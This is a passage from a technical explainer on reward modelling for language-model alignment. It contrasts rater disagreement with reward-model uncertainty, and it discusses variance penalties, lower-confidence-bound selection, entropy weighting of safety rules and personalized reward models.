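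Variance is unreliable when it is estimated from a small panel. Hahami and colleagues calculate that an estimate from five values has a typical relative error of about 71%. Their calculation was for sets of five reward models, but the same figure applies to five raters if their opinions follow a bell curve. With 30 reviewers, as in Carson and colleagues' experiment, the error is about 26%. A bonus or penalty based on the variance of five raw ratings would depend largely on chance for many responses.

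### Disagreement and uncertainty are often different

In Hahami and colleagues' work, σ is mainly the reward model's uncertainty, not disagreement between people. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) illustrate the difference in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They trained ten identical reward models on the same data and had each score a factual answer about who created Superman. The scores varied widely, although few people would disagree about whether the answer was right.

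Penalizing this kind of uncertainty makes sense because training favors responses with high estimated rewards, even when the estimates are wrong. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses, the worst of which has a very noisy reward estimate. A policy based on the estimates alone did worse than choosing at random in 39% of simulations, compared with 0.15% for a policy that also accounted for the noise.

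More data reduces uncertainty of this kind. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, choose the response with the highest lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of its reward. They prove that the expected loss compared with the best choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so four times as much data halves the loss. A penalty on disagreement would not shrink this way.

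A penalty on uncertainty can still lower the scores of divisive responses when σ partly measures disagreement. The effect is most direct in distributional preference learning, where σ describes the range of opinions.

When a panel is small, disagreement among raters also makes the mean rating uncertain. B's five ratings give its mean a standard error of about 0.87, so a developer can't be sure how much the wider population would like it. With 500 raters split in the same proportions, the standard error would be under 0.09. Caution about B would be reasonable with five raters, but with 500 a penalty would apply only to the disagreement itself.

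A developer can also deliberately treat disagreement as uncertainty. In another set of experiments, Banerjee and colleagues asked language models to stand in for a diverse population and give each text a range of scores for aesthetic value, with a wider range where people would probably disagree. They calculated a variance from the width of each range and multiplied the drift penalty by it, which gave the model being trained less freedom to favour texts likely to divide people.

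They trained 80 copies of each model with this method and 80 without it. The method reduced the variance in average reward between copies by a factor of 2.5 to 9, but it did not raise rewards overall. This made training more predictable, which may be useful, but for matters of aesthetic taste it is hard to see what harm the extra caution prevented.

Entropy weighting is another penalty that people could mistake for one on human disagreement. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model score about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule they calculated the entropy H of its scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over the available values and low when most are the same. Each rule's weight in the final reward is proportional to

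e^(−H/τ)

where τ, set to 2, controls how strongly the method favours low-entropy rules.

Rules with higher entropy were worse at predicting which response people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93 between entropy and accuracy. Entropy weighting scored 88.5% on the safety part of RewardBench, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. With a different starting model, the scores were 83.1% and 77.7%. Entropy weighting therefore seems useful for combining safety rules.

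But H measures how one rule's scores vary over thousands of responses, all scored by the same AI judge, so it doesn't depend on whether people agree about any particular response. High entropy also doesn't always mean a rule is poor. A rule that gives every good response a 1 and every bad one a 0 has more entropy than a useless rule that gives everything a 1. Li and colleagues prove that a high-entropy rule gets almost no weight in training, but their proof rests mostly on the assumption that such a rule doesn't score better responses higher.

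### Reward models that depend on the person

All of these rules and penalties choose one response for everyone. A reward model could instead take the annotator, or a group the annotator belongs to, as an extra input and predict how much that person would like a response. The developer could then give B to the three people who love it and A to the other two. The average rating across all five would be 4.6, compared with 4.0 if everyone got A. If the one person who loves C is among the two who dislike B, giving that person C raises the average to 4.8.

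Including information about annotators isn't enough by itself, because it depends on what the model uses the information for. Liu and colleagues assume that everyone shares the same underlying preferences and differs only in how reliably they follow them:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c × (s(A) − s(B))))

The model estimates c from information about the annotator, such as age or other demographic traits. When A's score is 1 point higher, an annotator with c = 2 picks A 88% of the time, one with c = 0 picks at random, and one with c = −1 picks A 27% of the time. Liu and colleagues interpret a negative c as a sign of non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. A group with consistently different tastes could also get a negative c, and the model would then use their choices as evidence for the response they like less.

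Serving different tastes requires scores that differ between people. Liu and colleagues cite several methods that use a separate reward model for each annotator, but Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on personalized reward models relied on simulated disagreements, with traits and frequencies chosen by the researchers. Real users are harder to predict, and a new user has given no ratings. A model conditioned on broad groups needs less data about each person, but it will misjudge people whose tastes differ from their group's.

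Personalization also doesn't solve the safety problem. The person who asks how to cut down a stop sign would probably give the harmful answer a 5, while the people it endangers would never rate it. A developer could personalize features such as style and length to each user's tastes, and apply a separate, cautious rule to predicted harm.
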